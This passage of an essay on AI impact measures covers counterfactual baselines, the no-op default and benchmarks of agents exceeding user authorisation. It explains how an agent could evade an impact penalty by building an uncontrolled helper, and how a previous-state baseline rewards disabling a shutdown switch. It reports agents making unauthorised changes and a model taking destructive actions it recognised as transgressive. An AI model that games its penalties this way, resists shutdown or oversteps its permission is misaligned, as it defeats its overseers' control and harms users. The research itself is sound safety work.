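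Changes that would have happened anyway are harder to deal with. Suppose a robot can take down a condemned wall, which changes 40 facts. If it doesn't, a contractor will do it the same afternoon and break some windows, changing 45. Under the narrow reading, the robot's penalty is at most 0.05, for the windows it saves. If the baseline also suspends the contractor, the penalty is 0.40 for doing the work and zero for standing aside, so the robot has a stronger reason to leave the job to the contractor, who does more damage. The designer must also decide whether to exclude other causes from the baseline, such as the contractor's competitors or the weather that would bring the wall down in a few years.

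Suspension fails the other way when an effect needs several agents. The table gives one pump's penalty when either pump can flood the room and when it takes both:

| | Other pump behaves as it would | Other pump off in both worlds | Shapley share | Joint impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pump floods the room | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| It takes both pumps | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use the zero in the bottom row. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob works out the vertical one. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever she does, so providing the correct coordinate has a low impact, and she provides it. Bob reasons in the same way, and the laser hits the asteroid. Each AI still has a reason not to escape or do other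 damage, because that would have a large impact even with the other AI off.

The method works only while neither AI knows that the other is on. If two robots could see each other, each would have to assume that the other was off even while watching it move. They would need elaborate explanations for what they saw, and their behaviour would be unpredictable. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI extend its idea of low impact to worlds where the other is on. But "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" also counts as low impact if Bob is assumed to be off. They found no easy way to exclude such concepts.

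### Copies and predictions

If the two pumps run the same program, the designer can turn both off in the comparison world by changing what the program outputs, as with the five robots and their carts. The second pump's behaviour doesn't depend causally on the first pump's, since no signal passes between them, but both depend logically on what the shared program computes. Each pump's penalty is 0 under the causal supposition and 0.40 under the logical one. Likewise, if the hospital's manager simulates the robot's program overnight and orders supplies based on that forecast, the order stays fixed under the causal supposition and changes under the logical one.

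The logical supposition doesn't cover every backup that is a copy. A standby pump receives different input from the pump it replaces, such as a signal that the other pump has failed. If the designer changes only what the program does on an ordinary morning, the copy still starts when it receives that signal. To keep both pumps off, the designer has to change the program's response to both inputs, which means changing its policy. Two copies that are each penalized 0.40 for one flood still have a total penalty of 0.80.

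A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreed account of what a logical supposition means. A program is a fixed computation. If program A outputs "pump" given certain observations, it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it outputs "stay off" for the same observations is supposing a contradiction. Almost any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that the room is dry and that it is flooded, so we can reason about such a world only until we reach the contradiction. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in the theory of agents, argues that *logical counterfactuals* are unsatisfactory for this reason.

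One of Taylor's two alternatives is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what follows if it takes each action and choose on that basis. Once it knows what it did, statements about what follows if it took another action are true only because their "if" clauses are false.

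This would be awkward for an impact penalty, because an overseer who calculated the penalty afterwards, knowing what the agent did, could no longer ask what would have followed from the no-op. Taylor accepts that this view makes it hard for one agent to judge another's actions, because the two know different things. The agent's own calculation can also go wrong. If the agent becomes certain in advance that it will pump, then "if I stay off, something terrible will happen" is vacuously true, because it will not stay off, and the agent may pump for that reason.

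The other alternative is *policy-dependent source code*, which Taylor came to prefer. On this view, if the robot had acted differently, it would have had a different program and would not have found that its program was A, so there is no contradiction. But the programmers would have had to write that different program, so the supposition changes the past, which makes it a form of backtracking. Using it as a baseline would add the differences in the programmers' work to the robot's impact.

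A critic objected that a world in which the agent has different code may be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent has learned that going left always yields a reward of 10 and going right yields 5. To consider going right, it must imagine a program that would go right despite that experience. Such programs may exist mostly in worlds where this choice rarely comes up and going right yields 100. The agent would then go right expecting 100, although it would get only 5 in the real world. Taylor agreed that such worlds may be strange, but thought it stranger still to imagine a perfect optimiser picking the worse option. An impact measure would have a similar problem, because it would compare the real hospital with one that differs for reasons unrelated to the robot.

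A designer can avoid these questions by defining the no-op as a physical event, such as a relay that cuts the pump's power whatever the program outputs. We can then suppose that the no-op occurs without contradiction and without imagining different programmers. But the relay affects only one machine, so if a copy next door would do the same work, the pump's measured impact is zero again.

Copies can also make the comparison circular. If people would respond to an idle agent by adjusting and restarting it, its baseline contains a slightly different agent. That agent may measure its own impact against a baseline in which it does nothing and people adjust it in turn. Turner asked where this would end, and expected that people would eventually try a completely different kind of agent.

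### Helpers that the agent builds

In *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that an agent incurs no stepwise penalty while it takes the no-op. It can therefore build a helper, or *subagent*, do nothing from then on, and leave the subagent to pursue the task without restriction. The penalty can deter this only while the agent is building the subagent.

Armstrong shows how to avoid that penalty too. He again uses attainable utility on a grid, with a blue button as the task and a red button as the only auxiliary goal, but now a press by any robot counts. The robot can assemble a helper from parts beside it, and programs the helper to keep out of the way if the robot sets off for the red button. At every stage of construction, the quickest way to get the red button pressed is still for the robot to walk there itself, so the attainable utility of the red-button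 goal never changes and the penalty is zero.

In reply, Krakovna called this a case of delayed effects, which stepwise penalties miss without inaction rollouts, whether or not there is a helper. With rollouts, the agent predicts what the helper will do while the agent does nothing, and is penalized for those effects when it builds the helper. The helper can't behave well only in the prediction, because the agent also does nothing after building it, so the predicted and real situations look the same to the helper. It could do so if the rollout used a different policy from the one the agent later follows.

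Armstrong answered that rollouts only turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the helper starts. Whether that is enough depends on the deviation measure. A measure based on the state of the world, like the share of hospital facts that differ, counts the helper's effects just as it would count the agent's own. But attainable utility is based on what the agent itself could achieve, which doesn't include the helper's abilities.

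The same grid shows the difference when the baseline is inaction from the start. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, and the measure penalises it only for getting closer. The short way to the blue button passes the red one, so to avoid a penalty the robot must take a corridor that takes 28 turns. A helper can go the short way in 9 turns. Even when the helper is next to the red button, the robot is still eight moves away and can't order the helper to press it, so there is no penalty. If γ is 0.9 and the helper takes six turns to build, the blue button is worth 0.21 if the robot builds the helper and 0.05 if it takes the corridor.

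This works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If it could shout "go south" and the helper obeyed, the red button would be one move away and the penalty would apply. To include the helper's abilities in the measure, the designer would have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong notes that a boulder rolling towards the blue button would work just as well, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve by choosing to go south.

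Helpers undermine a rule against gaining abilities much more than a rule against losing them. Suppose the robot gives the only pair of legs to a helper that doesn't take orders. The robot can no longer reach the red button, and a measure that counts losses detects this. A rule against gains is meant to prevent the robot from ever being able to press the button. With a helper, the rule only prevents the button from being pressed, because the helper may acquire any ability that it doesn't use. In Armstrong's extreme case, a helper carries the original agent in a box and promises to obey orders that the agent will never give.

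Krakovna thought designers could limit the problem through the choice of auxiliary goals. One goal could be to reach any state other than the one before the helper existed, so that whatever the helper did would affect it. Armstrong objected that this requires recognising a helper, and Krakovna replied that it requires recognising only the starting state. He also objected that the penalty for building the helper has to exceed the penalty for doing the task in the ordinary way, and an agent with a helper may be penalised only once. Krakovna agreed that a single penalty could be an advantage on a winding road, where rollouts penalise a driver for every turn of the wheel because the car would crash if the driver then did nothing. Krakovna regarded these repeated penalties as a fault in rollouts that needs fixing anyway.

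Turner proposed using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal. A helper that keeps the agent's measured ability down would then also keep the agent from achieving its goal, so there would seem to be no point in building it. Armstrong also found a way round this. The agent programs the helper so that, if finished on time, it holds the agent back for one turn and then pursues the goal. If the agent pauses instead, the helper starts one turn later and doesn't hold the agent back. The goal is worth the same either way, so the agent incurs no penalty for finishing the helper, and after that it does nothing. Turner accepted that the no-op comparison could still be exploited, but expected a better design to fix it.

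Nayebi addresses the problem outside the impact measure, with a guarantee that agents remain correctable even if they can create other agents. The guarantee applies to Nayebi's five ranked objectives used together, so it doesn't show that an impact penalty alone would restrain a helper agent.

The stepwise comparison excuses a helper, and Turner's rule excuses a nurse, because in both cases someone else acts after the agent's step is over. One commenter on Armstrong's argument compared this to asking who is responsible when Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among many other things, and the commenter expected that a robust measure would need to include many such details. Turner disagreed because simple measures had already worked in complex environments, and he thought that asking who was responsible was the wrong way to measure impact.

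## Is doing nothing the right default?

A hospital robot that stands still seldom does any harm, so doing nothing (the no-op) is a reasonable default policy for it. But a car on a winding road crashes if nobody steers it. Krakovna and colleagues raised this problem for the stepwise baseline in the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability. Under that baseline, an agent driving the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it too.

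### A car that crashes by default

Suppose 100 equally weighted facts describe the car and its surroundings, excluding the car's position. A crash would change 30 of them for the worse, including whether the coffee is in its cup. The table shows the deviation for one step under two default policies.

| What the agent does | Default is the no-op | Default is to follow the road |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the road | 0.30 | 0 |
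| Follows the road but spills the coffee | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Lets the car crash | 0 | 0.30 |

With the no-op as the default, the careful driver gets the largest penalty. Spilling the coffee reduces the penalty slightly, and crashing removes it. If getting round the bend is worth less than 0.30β to the agent, it does better to crash. These figures count changes in both directions, whereas a measure that counts only losses gives zero in all three rows of the no-op column, so it neither encourages nor discourages crashing.

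Inaction rollouts don't solve this problem. In a rollout, the agent steers round this bend and then does nothing, so the car crashes at the next one. The coffee ends up on the seats in both predicted futures, so spilling it now adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but they say it is hard to define such a policy without referring to the task. Even with a better default, the agent is not penalised for harm that the default policy would also cause. For example, if the road-following policy would drive through puddles and soak pedestrians, the agent can do the same without penalty.

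Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the agent harms neither its environment nor itself. Doing nothing meets this standard for a cleaning robot but not for an agent that must keep control of something. Using a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start of the episode doesn't always help either. If an agent takes over from a human driver on the highway, the car is already moving when the episode begins and will crash if the agent never acts. Experts could design a safe policy for each such task, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers must solve this problem before using impact penalties for continuous control.

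The handover example depends on when the inaction begins. The human driver let go of the wheel because the agent was taking over. If the designer assumes instead that the agent declined the handover, the human keeps driving and the car stays on the road. This is still a narrow counterfactual, because the human's driving depends on the agent's refusal. But an hour later the human might have taken a different exit, and the comparison would include everything that followed from that. Krakovna made a similar point on AXRP about agents that act continuously. A world where such an agent has always been idle drifts further from the real one over time, until comparing the two no longer seems relevant.

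### The crowded bus

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, approached the choice of baseline by asking what people find impactful. In Shah's view, news feels impactful when it changes how good someone expects their future to be, so someone who foresaw everything would never find anything impactful. The natural comparison is therefore with the *previous state*, how things stood just before the news.

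Krakovna replied with an example in which one person on a crowded bus steps on a passenger's foot and another steals her wallet. Comparing the passenger's state after the ride with her state before it gives the total impact on her from every source, which is a sore foot and a lost wallet. To find the impact of the person who stepped on her foot, we have to compare what happened with a case in which that person did nothing and the thief still took the wallet. Krakovna argued that an impact penalty should use the second comparison, since the first would penalise an agent for what everybody else did.

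A robot with a previous-state baseline would have a reason to stop the thief on the bus, but it would have the same reason to stop a customer from eating sushi, because the dish was there a moment ago. The previous-state baseline is a starting-state baseline that restarts at every step, and it encourages interference in the same way.

As Turner pointed out in the discussion of Vika's red-light example, comparing with the present moment also makes an agent resist shutdown. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 250 to an agent that can stay on and 0 to an agent that is off. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, letting them do so changes the value from 250 to 0, while disabling the switch leaves it at 250. The agent therefore incurs a penalty of 250β for cooperating, because attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve, and shutdown reduces that to nothing. The reader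 who had suggested the comparison expected the opposite, since an agent that lets people switch it off seems to have very little impact. With an inaction baseline, the shutdown also happens in the comparison world, so cooperating incurs no penalty.

### Asleep at the wheel or still at home

Shah then proposed comparing what the agent does with what people expected it to do. On the bus, this gives the same answer as the no-op, because nobody expects a particular passenger to step on their foot. The answers differ on the road, where the stepwise baseline compares other drivers' actions with a world in which they all fall unconscious at the wheel. That world is full of accidents and traffic jams, so every driver has an enormous impact on everybody else just by continuing to drive. If we compare with what people expected, ordinary driving has almost no impact, and a driver who falls unconscious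 has a large one.

Krakovna pointed out that if inaction begins earlier, the comparison is with drivers who never left their garages. Shah answered that the roads in that world would always be empty, so anyone driving in the real world would constantly feel the impact of being unable to drive at 120 miles per hour. It is also unclear when the inaction should begin, because a person's life has no obvious equivalent to the first step of a reinforcement learning episode.

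Krakovna also noted that expected behaviour is itself a counterfactual, because someone has to model how the world would have gone if everything had happened as expected. This requires a lot of subjective information, and even one person's expectations may conflict, as when someone is surprised by a friend's behaviour but also feels they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to code the idea, which was meant to predict what people would call impactful, and had no strong opinion about which baseline would best prevent a catastrophe. Shah still thought the driving example counted against the stepwise baseline, and suspected that there might be no natural baseline.

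An expectation baseline would also excuse any harm that people expect. If a robot breaks a vase every week, its owner will eventually come to expect it, and the penalty will fall to zero. The robot could speed this up by announcing its plans. A designer could prevent the penalty from disappearing by setting the baseline to what people expected before the robot first ran, or to what they are *entitled* to expect. The second option requires a judgement about how the robot ought to behave.

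Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to replace the no-op at each step, which would help represent what should normally happen. The penalised agent would then, in effect, improve on this simpler policy. In the car example, the simpler policy could follow the road. But somebody has to choose what to train it on, and it may drive so badly that the agent isn't penalised for a good deal of damage.

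### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method lets the designer choose any default policy. It is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want to do other things in the same place afterwards. Breaking a vase, for example, matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it, but it wouldn't matter if nobody ever used the room again.

The agent therefore gets an *auxiliary reward* on top of its task reward, for being able to carry out tasks that people might give it later. At each step $T$, it imagines that its current task might end and that a new task, drawn at random, asks it to reach some particular state. The auxiliary reward is

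$$\beta \,\Big(\sum_i V_i(s_T)\, F(i)\Big)\, D(s_T)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and β sets the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. The factor $D$ is 1 if the current task is over and 1 − γ otherwise, so 1 − γ acts as the chance that the task ends at each step. In a deterministic world, $V_i(s)$ is $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the smallest number of steps from state $s$ to the goal of task $i$. The agent gets more reward if it keeps more states reachable in a few steps.

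By itself, this reward encourages interference, as the sushi tests showed. Suppose a small world has two states, one with a dish of sushi on the belt and one with an empty belt. The agent can protect the dish or let somebody eat it, and an eaten dish can't be replaced. The two states are equally likely as future goals, and γ is 0.9. If the agent protects the dish, the goal of having a dish is worth 1 and the goal of having an empty belt is worth 0.9, for an average of 0.95. If somebody eats the dish, the goals are worth 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. The agent therefore does better by protecting the dish, even if it has no task.

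Krakovna and colleagues define interference in this way. Let $\pi'$ be the default policy, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total auxiliary reward that a policy $\pi$ earns from the starting state when the task reward is zero. The agent has an *interference incentive* if some policy $\pi$ gives

$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task should therefore have no reason to depart from the default.

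The imaginary reference agent from the sushi tests achieves this. It follows the default policy from the start, and the real agent earns the reward for a future task only once both have reached the goal. In a predictable world, if the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imaginary one needs $n'$, the task is worth

$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \min\big(\gamma^{n},\, \gamma^{n'}\big)$$

The imaginary agent has let somebody eat the sushi, so it can never complete a task that needs the dish, and neither agent gets any reward for that task. The average for protecting the dish falls to 0.45, while the average for letting somebody eat it stays at 0.5, so the agent now does slightly better by not interfering. On each task, the agent loses $\max(0, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n})$ relative to the default, which is the same quantity that relative reachability penalises. Krakovna told AXRP that it was reassuring to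 arrive at nearly the same measure from a different starting point.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the interference incentive in any predictable world. The proof holds for every default policy, including one that lets a car crash. For a driving agent with that default and no task reward, no action would score higher than crashing. The designer therefore still has to choose a good default.

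On AXRP, Daniel Filan pointed out another gap in the definition. It specifies only which policy is best when there is no task. It doesn't rank the other policies, and that ranking matters once a task gives the agent a reason to leave the default. Krakovna agreed that the definition was not final.

The experiments also included worlds in which nothing happens unless the agent acts. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent has to push a box out of its way. In two more, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, coins lie behind boxes, and the agent can reach the coins faster by pushing the boxes somewhere it can't retrieve them from. For comparison, some agents received a *reversibility reward* for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode. The future-task agents had the same results with and without a default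 policy.

| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, values from a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward worked only where the agent could do its task without an irreversible change. Collecting a coin is irreversible because the coin disappears, so the agent loses the reversibility reward whatever else it does and has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task agent still had a reason to be careful, because some future tasks involve moving a box. With three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, and the network version still caused about one side effect per episode.

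Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.3 and 1,000. They kept the highest one that still let the agent earn its full task reward or, for the network version, at least 90% of it. Unlike the search in their relative reachability experiments, this method doesn't require knowing the right behaviour in advance.

Doing nothing was harmless in all of these worlds, and on the sushi belt it was what the designer wanted from an agent with no task. The experiments therefore support having a default policy, but they can't show whether doing nothing is a good default in worlds where it causes harm.

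### What happens by default and what ought to happen

Krakovna and colleagues say the default policy should represent what happens by default and need not be safe or effective. Bad things may happen while the agent follows it, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't its side effects. The same default can therefore be used for every task. Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, require the default to be safe.

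A reader of Krakovna's post suggested that an impact measure should account for whether the default outcome is good or bad. The agent should act differently if the default is a pedestrian's death, but be penalized for changing a good default. Krakovna answered that specifying what ought to happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. She compared an idle agent to one that nobody ever deployed, whose impact would not include a death that happened in the meantime.

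The reader still felt that killing someone by doing nothing was different from merely doing nothing. Krakovna thought that part of this intuition came from the word "killing", which implies responsibility. She asked whether the reader would still have the intuition after describing the case as somebody dying while the agent did nothing. Turner asked the reader how anyone would know what ought to happen.

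Krakovna's argument is convincing for an agent that nobody deployed, but much less so for one driving a car in the middle of a journey. The agent drove the car to the bend, but the stepwise baseline holds that earlier driving fixed and so treats the crash as something that would have happened anyway. The comparison with an undeployed agent therefore supports a baseline of inaction from the start, as Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020, but gives little support to replacing only the latest action with a no-op.

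A default based on what ought to happen has a different drawback. If the default policy helps anyone who falls over, the agent is penalised whenever it fails to help. Many people would welcome this, especially after the test in which a penalised agent left a trapped person in a water vat. But the penalty then encourages some actions as well as discouraging others, so it acts as a second task reward. Any mistake in the designer's idea of good behaviour gives the agent a reason to interfere. The designer can limit this by having the default cover only how the agent operates what it controls. For a self-driving car, the default could be to stay on the road, which requires no judgment about how pedestrians should live.

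Every default needs some human input. The no-op needs somebody to say which action counts as doing nothing, and Krakovna told AXRP that the choice is clear in toy environments but not in the real world. A safe policy needs an expert who knows the task. An expectation baseline needs a record of what people expected, and when they disagree, somebody has to decide whose expectations count.

Designers can also put human preferences into the deviation measure. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure containing no information about preferences probably can't be useful, and gave an example from Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the bucket held ordinary water, nobody minds, but if it held a special kind of water, somebody may mind a great deal. An idle robot would have left the bucket standing in both cases, so the no-op baseline doesn't distinguish them.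 Krakovna suggested that preferences could enter through the features used to describe the world or through the weights on different future tasks. This wouldn't help with the coffee, because the no-op world has coffee on the seats too. A loss-only measure would therefore count no loss, however much people value clean seats.

### What tests of current agents compare with

Recent tests of software agents mostly compare an agent's actions with what the user authorised. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the set of unauthorised changes in a run $\tau$ is

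$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Here $W(\tau)$ contains every change the agent made to emails, calendars and tickets, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ adds a few bookkeeping changes that follow from them. Suppose a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent sends the reply but also comments on a linked internal ticket. Both actions are changes relative to an idle agent, but only the comment goes beyond what the user authorised. The benchmark can therefore distinguish breaking eggs for an omelette from breaking a vase without a scaling factor, because a request for an omelette includes breaking the eggs.

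The agents made unauthorised changes in 11.0% of the runs designed to tempt them into doing more than the user had asked. Across all tasks, the rate was 9.4% when the item to be changed stood alone and 22.1% when it belonged to a structure such as a recurring series of meetings, where an agent might cancel the whole series instead of one meeting.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges that permission and harm are different. The test records whether a change was authorised and whether outsiders could see it, but not how much damage it did. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so about equally often whether or not the extra action directly threatened safety or privacy. A test that checked only for harm would miss many of these cases.

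*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents exceed a user's permission when they could have avoided it. Every task can be completed within the user's limits but also offers a useful, unauthorised shortcut, as in the example of the vase on the shortest path. The benchmark covers data access, tool use, the scope of the request and how long the agent may keep working.

Users seldom write down what is off-limits, so an agent usually has to infer it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test which states the limits in the prompt no longer measures the agent's ability to infer them, because the agent only has to check its actions against the text. The user's unstated limits are close to Shah's expectations, but benchmark builders set those limits for each task before the agent runs.

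Developers' own reports use similar categories. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in tests in realistic browsing and office settings, GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get round controls. It also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI cautioned in a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them.

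Comparing an agent's changes with what the user authorised doesn't remove the problem of the unsafe no-op, because an agent that changes nothing can't make an unauthorised change. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a customer database to a new server. The agent deletes the old copy, as the user allowed, and then stops before restoring the data on the new server. The authorisation check finds no violation, because the user permitted every change and the damage comes from the step the agent didn't take. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks separately whether the agent met the user's goal, so it would record this run as an unfinished task, just as it would if the agent had never touched the database.
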